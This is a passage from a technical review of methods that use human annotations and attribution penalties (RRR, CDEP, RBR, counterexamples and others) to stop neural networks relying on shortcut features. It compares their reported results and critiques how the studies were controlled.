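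They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features, because human annotations can be imprecise. Each example has its own mask, so a person can mark a pixel as irrelevant in one image but not in another.

### Decoy MNIST and Iris-Cancer

MNIST is a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. To make Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues added a 4 × 4 pixel patch to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the patch for digit $y$ has brightness $255-25y$, so a 0 comes with a white patch and a 9 with a very dark one. In the test images, the patch's brightness is random.

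Their network had two hidden layers and reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary MNIST. On Decoy MNIST, it classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. Random guessing would give 10%, so the network had also learned something about the digits' shapes. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant and trained with the penalty, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary MNIST.

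Iris-Cancer is a tabular version of the same problem. Each of its 100 examples combines 30 measurements of a tumour with four measurements of an iris flower, and each class of tumour is paired with one species of iris. The flower features therefore predict the label but have nothing to do with cancer. Across 350 random splits of the data, networks trained without a penalty averaged 92% test accuracy with the flower features and 81% when the researchers removed them from the test set. Networks trained with a penalty on those features had almost the same accuracy with and without them.

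Unlike the PEAR experiments, both tests measure accuracy after a known shortcut stops working. But the shortcuts were artificial and the annotations were perfect. A developer with the same information could have deleted the flower columns or blacked out the corners instead, so although the penalty worked, these experiments don't show that it was needed.

### Switching between two rules

Ross and colleagues' toy colour task uses images of 5 × 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels are all the same colour and the three top-middle pixels are all different colours. In the other class, neither rule holds. Either rule is enough to classify every image correctly, but models given ordinary training learned the corner rule every time.

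Marking the corners as irrelevant made the network learn the top-middle rule. This took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset, when annotated examples appeared in training batches at random. When every batch included some, 50 examples (0.2%) were enough to make the network switch rules consistently. With intermediate numbers of annotations or penalty strengths, the network used a mixture of both rules.

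Annotations can also reduce the training data a model needs. When the researchers marked everything except the corners, the network needed fewer than 100 training examples to reach 95% accuracy, compared with almost 10,000 without the penalty. For cases where nobody knows which features to mark, they proposed training a series of models, each penalised for using the features that earlier ones relied on.

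### Setting the penalty without clean validation data

Developers usually choose a setting such as $\lambda_1$ by comparing accuracy on validation data. This fails if the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. On Decoy MNIST, an unpenalised network would do better on validation images with informative patches than a network that ignored the patches, so developers would choose to apply no penalty.

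Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the gradient penalty are roughly equal in size. In their tests, this setting also gave the highest accuracy on data without the shortcut, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. If $\lambda_1$ is much too large, the cross-entropy term becomes negligible and the network does no better than guessing. They set $\lambda_1$ to 1,000 in most experiments, but the right value depends on the scale of the attributions. This rule needs no clean data, though equal terms may not give the best result on a new problem.

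### Penalising groups of features

A method called CDEP, which Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, introduced, replaces the input gradient with a score for a whole group of features. Contextual decomposition splits the network's output into $\beta$, the part due to the chosen group, and $\gamma$, everything else. It calculates the split layer by layer. In a linear layer, $\beta$ is the weighted sum of what comes from the group, and non-linear layers need a rule for dividing the result. If $t_{i,S}$ is the score a person wants for group $S$ in example $i$, the loss is

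$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_i\sum_S\big\lVert\beta(x_{i,S})-t_{i,S}\big\rVert_1$$

Setting the target to zero trains the network to ignore the group. The calculation needs no derivative with respect to the input, so training avoids second derivatives. Training can also freeze a pretrained network's early layers and fine-tune only the last ones, which saves time and memory.

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on a real shortcut in skin-lesion photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). About half the benign images contain a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones do. Marking the patches by hand would have been slow, so the researchers found them automatically by looking for segments whose colour differed sharply from typical white skin. The table gives averages over three training runs.

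| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | .87 | .56 | .93 |
| Ordinary, with patch images removed | .88 | .59 | .93 |
| RRR | .75 | .46 | .86 |
| CDEP | .89 | .61 | .94 |

CDEP did best, but its lead over removing the patch images from training was small. The RRR result is weak evidence against penalising gradients, because memory limits required small batches and a low learning rate and prevented a wide search for better settings. The test sets also left out the dangerous case, a malignant lesion with a patch, because the collection contains none.

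The advantage of scoring groups is clearer on ColorMNIST, where every digit has its own colour in training and the test images invert the colours. An ordinary network scored 0.2%. Masks can't fix this, because the same pixels carry both colour and shape. With CDEP, Rieger and colleagues instead penalised the scores of single pixels, which on their own reveal colour but not shape, and left the scores of groups unpenalised. Accuracy rose to 31.0%, compared with 0.2% for RRR, but the network still got more than two thirds of the images wrong. On Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut has its own pixels, RRR reached 99.0% and CDEP 97.2%.

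CDEP also helped models trained on film reviews with planted shortcuts. When one extra word marked positive training reviews and another marked negative ones, CDEP raised accuracy on clean test reviews from 56.6% to 75.4%. When the shortcut was the choice between "the" and "a", accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.2%.

CDEP can also raise a feature's importance. Rieger and colleagues trained networks to predict whether defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend within two years. An ordinary network flagged 47% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 22% of the white ones. Hiding race from the network barely helped (44% and 23%), because other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. Using the penalty to make the network rely more on race lowered the rates to 39% and 20% without reducing accuracy. A person who marked race as irrelevant would probably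 have made the network less fair by this measure.

### Priors on the pattern of attributions

Masks and targets require someone to decide how much each feature should matter. With the "attribution priors" of Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, a developer can describe the overall pattern of the attributions instead. These priors use an explainer called expected gradients, which replaces IntGrad's single baseline with random examples from the training data:

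$$\text{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $D$ is the training data, and $\alpha$ picks a random point on the line between $x'$ and $x$. During training, a single random draw per example is enough, because the errors average out over many steps. This avoids most of the computation that IntGrad requires.

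One prior penalises differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. On CIFAR-10, it made the attribution maps smoother and more than doubled accuracy on very noisy images. But it lowered ordinary test accuracy from 93% to 85%, because Erion and colleagues had accepted any drop of up to 10%. When they limited the drop to 1%, robustness to noise improved modestly.

Another prior uses a graph of which genes interact, and penalises unequal attributions between connected genes:

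$$R=\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\,(\bar\phi_i-\bar\phi_j)^2$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection and $\bar\phi_i$ is the average size of gene $i$'s attributions. The task was to predict how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs, using gene data from 218 patients and keeping the test patients out of training. The prior improved predictions significantly over ten training runs ($p=0.002$). A randomly rewired graph gave no significant improvement ($p=0.23$), so the gain came from the biological information and not just from evening out the attributions. Applying the same prior to plain gradients did not help significantly either.

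The third prior rewards sparsity, which means that a few features receive most of the total attribution. Erion and colleagues trained networks to predict survival over ten years using data from only 100 people, and repeated this for 200 random samples. Networks trained with the prior were more accurate and sparser than those trained with penalties on weights or gradients.

None of these priors requires anyone to mark a feature as wrong, and only the gene graph contains knowledge about particular features. Smoothness and sparsity do not distinguish a shortcut from a robust feature. In Decoy MNIST, the patch is a block of 16 adjacent, equally bright pixels, so a network that relied on it could have fairly smooth and highly concentrated attributions.

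Erion and colleagues also dispute the efficiency claims for CDEP. They attribute its reported advantage over expected gradients, their own method, to errors in Rieger and colleagues' reimplementation, and say that expected gradients often trains faster.

### Using the influence of training examples

An influence function estimates how the trained parameters would change if a training example changed slightly. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, use a simplified version in their penalty, which they call RBR. The full formula multiplies $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$, which measures how changing a feature would change the parameters' gradient, by the inverse of the loss's Hessian. They leave out the inverse Hessian, sum over the parameters and multiply the result $I_{nd}$ by the input gradient:

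$$\lambda\sum_{n,d}\big(A_{nd}\,I_{nd}\,\text{Grad}_{nd}\big)^2$$

Because the penalty multiplies the gradient by the influence term, a marked feature can keep a large gradient with almost no penalty if its influence term is near zero. The paper also describes using a mask value of −1 to encourage reliance on a feature, but the printed formula squares the mask, so −1 and 1 would have the same effect.

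Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network to tell photographs of horses from those of dogs, and it often relied on a source tag in the corner of the image. In a second task, detecting disease in leaf samples, the network often used the background. To measure reliance without an explainer, the researchers scrambled either the marked region or everything outside it. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would give about 50%.

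| Task | Region left intact | Ordinary | RRR | RBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse or dog | everything except the tag | 71 | 81 | 84 |
| Horse or dog | only the tag | 74 | 65 | 76 |
| Leaf disease | leaf | 50 | 54 | 62 |
| Leaf disease | background | 70 | 54 | 51 |

RBR gave the highest accuracy when the researchers scrambled the marked region. But on the horse and dog images, it also left the network slightly better at classifying from the tag alone, whereas RRR reduced accuracy from the tag alone by 9 points. Shao and colleagues count RBR as a success because 84 is higher than 76, although the same comparison favours RRR more strongly (81 against 65). The case for RBR is better on the leaf images, where the background became almost useless to the network and accuracy from the leaf alone rose by 12 points to 62%, which is still low.

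### Letting a person correct the explanations

A person who corrects only wrong answers would have little to do on Decoy MNIST, where the ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right. Explanatory interactive learning, which Teso and Kersting introduced in 2019, lets the person correct the explanations as well. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, divide the process into four repeated steps:

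1. **Select:** the system picks an example, at random or because the model is uncertain about it.
2. **Explain:** the model makes a prediction, and an explainer highlights the features behind it.
3. **Obtain:** a person checks both and marks any features the model should not have used.
4. **Revise:** the system retrains the model with this correction.

The last step can use RRR or any of the other penalties. Schramowski and colleagues applied RRR's penalty to Grad-CAM heatmaps in 2020. Another method, HINT, rewards high Grad-CAM scores on the features a person marks as relevant.

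Teso and Kersting's own method trains on counterexamples and needs no attribution in the loss. If a person marks the grey patch in a picture of a 3, the system adds copies of the picture to the training data, still labelled 3, with random pixels in place of the patch. The patch then predicts the label less well. The method works with any model and any explainer, because the explanation only shows the person what to correct.

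### Six methods on the same tests

Friedrich and colleagues compared six of these methods on Decoy MNIST, Decoy Fashion (a version with pictures of clothes), and the ISIC skin-lesion images. They simulated human feedback with masks that marked the known shortcuts or, for HINT, the relevant pixels. The skin-lesion test set contained no images with patches. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, and its last column gives training time on Decoy MNIST.

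| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion | Skin lesions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 | 96 |
| RRR (input gradient) | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 | 492 |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 | 291 |
| RBR | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 1,009 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 | 451 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 | 286 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 178 |
| Ordinary training without decoys | 98.8 | 89.1 | – | – |

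The original RRR matched training on clean images in both decoy tests. Counterexamples came close in less than half the time. HINT failed completely on Decoy Fashion, perhaps because rewarding the right region does not stop a network from also using the wrong one. RBR took about twice as long as RRR. Shao and colleagues had measured a smaller gap, with 9 minutes for RBR and 7 for RRR.

These figures probably overstate how well the methods work, because Friedrich and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by the model's accuracy on the decoy test sets. A developer who didn't know the shortcut would not have such a test set. The chosen strengths ranged from 0.1 for HINT to 1,000,000 for CDEP.

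No method improved accuracy on the skin lesions. Rieger and colleagues had found a small gain for CDEP on data from the same source, but they measured AUC and F1, which are more informative than accuracy when one class is much larger than the other.

Friedrich and colleagues also measured the percentage of pixels in the shortcut region to which an explainer gives above-average attributions. The table shows the results on Decoy MNIST.

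| Training | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| RRR, penalising input gradients | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| RRR, penalising Grad-CAM | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |

Each penalty affected the explainer in its own loss most, but the held-out explainers improved too. After RRR, LIME still highlighted about a third of the patch, although the network was as accurate as one trained without patches. The patch is therefore unlikely to have affected many predictions, and LIME's remaining score is probably mostly error.

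On the skin lesions, lower scores did not clearly mean less reliance on the shortcut. RRR halved the input-gradient score on the patches, from 33.2% to 16.6%. But Friedrich and colleagues also compared accuracy on test sets with and without patches in the benign images. The ordinary network was 4.6 points more accurate with the patches, which they take as a sign that it used them. After RRR, the difference was 6.1 points. Lesions photographed with patches may be easier to classify for other reasons, but that would not explain why the difference grew.

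Feedback from real people will sometimes be wrong or incomplete. For RRR, a mask that covered only half of each patch worked almost as well as a full one, raising accuracy on Decoy MNIST by 19.6 points instead of 19.9. With counterexamples, the half mask raised accuracy by only 6.7 points instead of 20.0, because half of the patch stayed in the added images. Masks in arbitrary places that covered neither the patch nor the digit should have made no difference. With these masks, RRR gained 3.3 points, well within the variation between runs, and RBR collapsed in some runs. CDEP gained 17.8 points, almost as much as the 18.2 it gained with correct masks, so its gains may not come from the information in the masks.

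RRR needed only a few dozen annotated images out of 60,000 to overcome the patches, while counterexamples took many more. Friedrich and colleagues also trained networks normally for 50 passes before switching each method on. All the methods except CDEP and RBR repaired the network, so in these small tests a finished model could be corrected without starting again.

### The information an agreement penalty lacks

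Decoy MNIST shows what a mask adds. Let $s$ be the brightness of the patch and $s_k=255-25k$ its training value for digit $k$. The corners of MNIST images are normally black, so a network can calculate $s$ by adding up all the corner pixels and dividing by 16. Suppose it gives digit $k$ the score

$$z_k=c\,\Big(s_k\,s-\tfrac12 s_k^2\Big)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The highest score always goes to the digit whose brightness is closest to $s$. This network classifies every training image correctly without looking at the digit, and a large enough $c$ brings its cross-entropy close to zero.

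Each score is linear in the pixels, so Grad and PEAR's version of IntGrad would agree perfectly and PEAR's penalty would be zero. A network that relies entirely on the shortcut can therefore come close to the minimum of both terms in PEAR's loss. Reading handwriting well probably requires a less linear function, so the agreement penalty might even push the network towards using the patch. RRR would give the same network a large penalty, because all its non-zero gradients are in the corners, including the one where a person has marked the patch.

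## Do the gains come from the right reasons?

Methods such as RRR can improve accuracy when a shortcut stops working, but the corrected attributions may not be the cause. An extra loss term also makes a network fit its training data less closely, which alone can reduce its reliance on a shortcut. Researchers have tested for this by giving the methods wrong annotations and by using correct annotations without attributions.

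### Random regions worked as well as relevant ones

In visual question answering, networks that answer questions about photographs often learn to guess from the question alone. The dataset VQA-CPv2 reveals this because the common answers differ between training and test. For yes/no questions, "no" is more common in training and "yes" in the test. HINT and a similar method, SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning), use human annotations to make the network's answers more sensitive to the relevant parts of the image. Both raise test accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points.

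Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with wrong annotations. In one version they inverted the human importance scores, so the network learned to favour irrelevant regions. In two others they used random scores, one set kept fixed and the other redrawn on every pass through the data. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The same network scored 40.1% without either method.

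| Regions favoured in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 |

None of the differences between these versions was statistically significant. HINT's relevant and random versions were also both right or both wrong on about 91% of the questions, so they probably improved in much the same way.

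The human annotations had some effect on the attributions. With HINT, the rank correlation between the network's sensitivities and the human scores rose from .01 to .10, compared with about .05 for random regions. But this made no difference to accuracy. Even after training on relevant regions, the region the network was most sensitive to was not among the three most relevant for 70% of HINT's correct answers.

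Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, in which the extra loss makes the network fit the training data less closely and so rely less on which answers were common there. HINT lowered training accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9%. Nearly all of its gain on the test came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2%. On VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and testing, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

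They then tried a loss that contains no image annotations at all:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{BCE}(p,y)+\lambda\,\text{BCE}(p,0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, $p$ contains the network's scores for the possible answers, and $y$ contains the correct scores. The second term pushes every score towards zero, even when the answer is right. Applying this loss to just 1% of the training data gave 48.9% on VQA-CPv2. It is not obvious why this works, because with $\lambda=1$ a network that fully minimised the loss would halve all its scores, which keeps their order and so gives the same answers as before. The gain must come from what brief fine-tuning does before the loss is fully minimised.

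How far this result extends to RRR depends on where the shortcut is. In VQA-CPv2 it is in the question, so no annotation of the image can mark it, whereas in Decoy MNIST the mask covers it. The VQA-CPv2 test also reverses the common answers, so anything that weakens the model's tendency to answer "no" will raise the score.

### Attributions and accuracy moved separately on X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, built two medical tasks with a known shift between training and test data. In the first, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection, and in the test 90% came from the other. The masks for this task kept only a central circle of the image. In the second task, networks had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut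 was whether the X-ray passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. The masks here were boxes that experts had drawn around the affected areas.

RRR and GradMask penalise attributions outside the mask. GradMask uses the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. Three other methods scramble the pixels outside the same masks. The simplest trains only on scrambled images. ActDiff trains on ordinary images but penalises the distance between the network's internal representations of an image and its scrambled copy. The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those representations apart, and trains the first network to stop it from doing so.

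To measure overlap, the researchers took as many top-scoring pixels as the mask contained, then divided the area they shared with the mask by the total area the two covered. The table shows this overlap for input gradients, along with AUC under the shift.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | .70 | .40 | .20 | .10 |
| RRR | .57 | .38 | .21 | .11 |
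| GradMask | .74 | .57 | .49 | .17 |
| ActDiff | .73 | .62 | .68 | .08 |
| Adversarial | .68 | .36 | .62 | .10 |
| Scrambled images only | .77 | .38 | .56 | .07 |

On the heart task, training on scrambled images gave the highest AUC without increasing the overlap, although results varied a lot between runs. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff improved AUC the most while its overlap fell slightly, and GradMask had the highest overlap but an AUC no better than chance. GradMask still improved on the ordinary network, whose AUC of .20 shows that it was following the shortcut in the wrong direction. A network can get from .20 to .50 by ignoring the view, but it must recognise pneumonia to go higher.

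When Viviano and colleagues removed the correlation between view and disease, ActDiff lowered AUC from .76 to .60, so its benefit depended on the data containing a shortcut.

The attribution methods may have had little chance of working on the pneumonia task, because the view changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the edges of the image, and a mask cannot exclude a shortcut that is also inside it. In a synthetic task where the shortcut was a small box in a corner, AUC and overlap improved together. The researchers chose their settings on validation images with the same reversed correlation as the test images, so the gains in the table are probably larger than a developer could expect without such data.

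### Why a zero gradient is not enough

Even a mask that covers the shortcut exactly may not stop a network from using it. Suppose a shortcut feature $s$ is always 0 or 1 in the training data, and the model's output depends on it through

$$f(s)=3s^2-2s^3,\qquad f'(s)=6s(1-s)$$

The slope is zero at both training values, so RRR's penalty is zero. But the output still rises from 0 to 1 as $s$ changes from 0 to 1. All of the change happens between the data points, where the penalty never looks. (IntGrad with a baseline of 0 would give the shortcut a score of 1 at $s=1$.)

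Smoothness limits this problem. If the second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size and the slope is zero at both ends, the output can change by at most $M/4$ between them. Making $M$ small would close the gap, but general smoothing also restricts how the model can use the relevant features.

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) prove a related result for Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions with adjustable smoothness. Even if the slope along the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, changing that feature still changes the output. The change becomes negligible only if the functions are very smooth. They saw the same effect in a small neural network with two input features. RRR made the network's decision boundary ignore the second feature near each training point, but the boundary curved between those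 points until they added strong weight decay.

Their alternative is to change the marked features during training and require the right answer anyway. With a mask $m$ that is 1 on irrelevant features, the loss is

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\alpha\max_{|\varepsilon_i|\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+\varepsilon\odot m),y\big)$$

where $\varepsilon\odot m$ changes only the marked features, each by at most $\kappa$. The second term acts on the model's outputs away from the data points, so it would penalise the curve above if $\kappa$ were large enough. Finding the worst change exactly is too hard for most networks. Heo and colleagues either searched for it with gradient steps or calculated an upper limit on the loss for every allowed change. They also tried plain random noise.

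Adding random noise to the irrelevant features during training works poorly when many of them carry the shortcut. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features all equal the label $y$, and one relevant feature equals $y$ plus noise with variance $1/K$. Heo and colleagues show that a linear model trained this way gives the relevant feature a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K=10$, that is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature but only 0.10 for 90. With 90, each irrelevant feature gets a tiny weight, and the random changes average out.

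### What the attribution term adds to perturbations

Heo and colleagues compared these methods on three image tasks. Their version of Decoy MNIST is harder than the original because the decoy fills half the image and can be on either side. The other two are the leaf-disease and skin-lesion tasks from the previous section. The table gives accuracy in percent for the worst group. The groups are the classes, except for skin lesions, where they are combinations of class and patch.

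| Training | Decoy MNIST | Leaf disease | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| RRR | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Worst-case search and RRR | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Upper limit | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Upper limit and RRR | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

Searching for the worst-case perturbation beat RRR on every task when both used the same masks. But adding RRR's penalty to a perturbation method improved the result in five of six cases, and roughly doubled accuracy on Decoy MNIST. So the attribution penalty can improve on perturbations alone, particularly when the marked region is large.

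On Decoy MNIST, RRR reduced the typical gradient on the decoy to 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit. With the upper-limit method, the decoy's gradient was much larger, at 6.7, but only about a twentieth of the digit's. RRR had therefore shrunk the gradients on the relevant pixels too, so some of its effect may come from general smoothing, which needs no mask.

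On the skin lesions, RRR also raised accuracy from 55.9% to 67.1% on benign images without patches but lowered it from 79.6% to 63.2% on malignant ones. A network can produce this pattern just by classifying more images as benign. Combining worst-case search with RRR did better than RRR alone on both groups, with 69.6% on benign images and 70.4% on malignant ones.

### The same masks without attributions

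A larger comparison, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026), separates the use of masks from the use of attributions. The researchers pasted pictures of clothes onto small photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the class, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images and was random in the test images.

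Their four losses come from VisFIS, a 2022 method by Ying, Hase and Bansal, and all use a mask of the clothing. Two act on input gradients, one by penalising attributions outside the mask and the other by aligning attributions with it. The other two change the input. One trains the network to classify a copy that shows only the clothing, and the other trains it to give every class the same probability when the clothing is hidden.

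Training on the clothing alone improved accuracy under the shift by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The attribution losses improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points, but raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points. This increase carried over well to SmoothGrad and IntGrad, which also use gradients, and less reliably to LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image.

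Dembinsky and colleagues also measured reliance directly by testing the networks on images with only the clothing or only the shortcut. Training on the clothing alone shifted reliance most clearly for the square and for strongly correlated backgrounds. It worked less well for the tint, which also covers the clothing, and the attribution losses were more competitive in that case.

More plausible explanations were not always more faithful. With the square at 95% correlation, all four losses together made the network rely more on the clothing, and the explainers highlighted it more. But the explainers scored lower on a test that replaces pixels in order of importance and measures how soon the prediction changes. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations shifted towards the clothing more than the network's reliance did.

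The researchers chose the strength of each loss using accuracy on the test with random shortcuts, so the gains are probably overstated for all the methods. They did not train with random masks for comparison, so some of the small gain from the attribution losses could come from ordinary regularisation.

### Group labels instead of masks

Some methods need only a group label for each image, such as "benign with a patch". Group DRO trains a network to reduce the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) first trains the network normally, then retrains only its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. The shortcut doesn't predict the label in that set, so retraining tends to make the last layer rely on it less. DFR can work only if the earlier layers have already learned the robust features.

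DFR can do well with little extra data. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports that DFR reached 87.5% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and that the groups need not be exactly equal in size. The gain was much smaller on satellite images in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025), where DFR raised worst-group test accuracy from 31.0% to 32.4% and lowered overall accuracy from 50.9% to 48.6%. That study took the balanced set from the training data, so DFR had no additional images to learn from.

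In Heo and colleagues' tests, Group DRO reached 58.5% on the worst group of skin lesions, just below RRR's 60.2%, but its average accuracy was about 10 points lower. It was much worse than RRR on the other two tasks. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair to Group DRO, since a mask for every image contains more information than a group label. Masks also usually take longer to make, so RRR requires more annotation work for the same number of images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that the original papers on these methods use different datasets, metrics and training procedures, and calls for comparisons under the same conditions.

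One clear advantage of masks is that developers can use them even when the data lack examples from some groups. The skin-lesion collection has no malignant images with a patch, so a developer can't build a balanced set from it but can still mark the patches in the benign images. When such counterexamples are available, group labels are probably the lower-effort option to try first.

### When the correct mask matters

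The best evidence for RRR is that it can fail when the masks are wrong. Friedrich and colleagues found this on Decoy MNIST, and the contrast was larger on Decoy Fashion. The table shows the percentage-point change in test accuracy on Decoy Fashion compared with ordinary training.

| Method | Correct masks | Arbitrary masks |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | +31.1 | +1.4 |
| Counterexamples | +29.4 | −1.2 |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | +20.3 | +7.9 |
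| CDEP | +18.4 | +12.2 |

Almost all of RRR's gain came from marking the right pixels, but about two thirds of CDEP's gain remained when the masks marked nothing useful. Training on counterexamples made use of the mask's information nearly as well as RRR did, without an attribution term in the loss. In a similar test, Erion and colleagues' gene graph did better than a random graph.

These results are compatible with those on visual question answering, where no annotation of the image could mark the shortcut.

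Another defence is that the explainers are at fault. The VisFIS paper argues that more plausible explanations should improve predictions only if they are also faithful. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) similarly blames unreliable attributions for the weakness of earlier penalties. Its loss also makes the attributions robust, and it reports 20% fewer test errors than the best existing methods. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) found that training with masks beat training without them, and that masks learned for the task beat fixed ones. The second comparison is more informative because both versions include an attribution loss and only the masks differ. Still, neither comparison shows how a random mask would have performed.

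### Controls for an agreement penalty

A control for an agreement penalty could randomise the target, since there is no mask to randomise. PEAR compares Grad with IntGrad for the same input, whereas the control would compare Grad for one input with IntGrad for another chosen at random. This would keep the second derivatives and the pressure towards similar rankings, but remove the requirement that two explainers agree about one prediction. If the control improved accuracy under a shift as much as PEAR did, explainer agreement would not be the cause. Drawing a new random ranking at every step would be too weak a control, because such rankings are as likely to favour a feature as to oppose it and their effects would largely cancel.

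A plain penalty on the size of the gradient, $\lambda\lVert\nabla_x f\rVert^2$, would test whether general smoothing is enough. In a linear model, this is the same as an L2 penalty on the weights. Suppose a causal feature and a shortcut are identical in the training data, both have variance 1, and the label equals either of them. A model could put a weight of 1 on the shortcut and 0 on the cause. Minimising the squared error plus $\lambda(w_{\text{cause}}^2+w_{\text{shortcut}}^2)$ instead gives

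$$w_{\text{cause}}=w_{\text{shortcut}}=\frac{1}{2+\lambda}$$

Even a tiny penalty halves the reliance on the shortcut, without any information about which feature is the shortcut. Raising $\lambda$ further shrinks both weights equally. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) proves more generally that L2 penalties reduce the weights on shortcuts but can also suppress causal features. An L1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, may put all the weight on the shortcut. Schwarzschild and colleagues' comparison with weight decay is close to this control, but they measured agreement between explainers, not accuracy under a shift.

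The models should also be equally accurate on ordinary test data. A developer could adjust each penalty until it lowers accuracy by, say, one percentage point, and then compare the models under the shift. Otherwise, a stronger penalty might do better only because it disrupts the training fit more, as HINT did. Choosing the penalty strengths on data without the shift would remove another advantage that many of these experiments allowed. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting training accuracy, since a model that used the relevant evidence should not need to do much worse on the training data to do better on the test data.

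## What does agreement between separately trained models show?

An agreement penalty compares two explainers on one model. Applying one explainer to several separately trained models instead tests how far the data determine which features an accurate model relies on. If accurate models rely on different features, the data allow more than one choice. If they rely on the same features, those features may be robust, or they may be a shortcut that every model learned.

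### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set contains all the models that predict about equally well on the same data. If $M^*$ is the best available model, $L$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance, the set is

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon=\{M : L(M)\le(1+\epsilon)\,L(M^*)\}$$

Some papers instead include every model whose accuracy is within a few percentage points of the best.

A small example shows why such models can rely on different features. Suppose the outcome is $y=x_1+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1. A second feature, $x_2$, has no effect of its own but has correlation $r$ with $x_1$, and both features have mean 0 and variance 1. The model $(1-t)\,x_1+t\,x_2$ moves a share $t$ of the weight to $x_2$, and its expected squared error is

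$$1+2t^2(1-r)$$

With a tolerance of 5%, $t$ can be at most 0.16 if the features are uncorrelated, but as much as 0.71 if their correlation is 0.95. In the correlated case, the Rashomon set therefore includes models that rely mainly on the feature with no effect. Noise also enlarges the set. With a noise variance of 4, both limits on $t$ double.

### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

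For *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 recurrent networks on AG News. For each dataset, the networks saw the same examples in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. Almost all of them qualified, except on a dataset of radar signals, where 51 of the 100 did.

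The remaining networks had nearly identical outputs. The average distance between two networks' predicted probabilities ranged from 0.002 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. But even when two networks predicted the same class for an input, their attributions often had different top features, and the amount of overlap varied widely from pair to pair. On the tabular data, attributions from gradient-based explainers were more similar when the researchers measured the plain distance between them instead of comparing top features.

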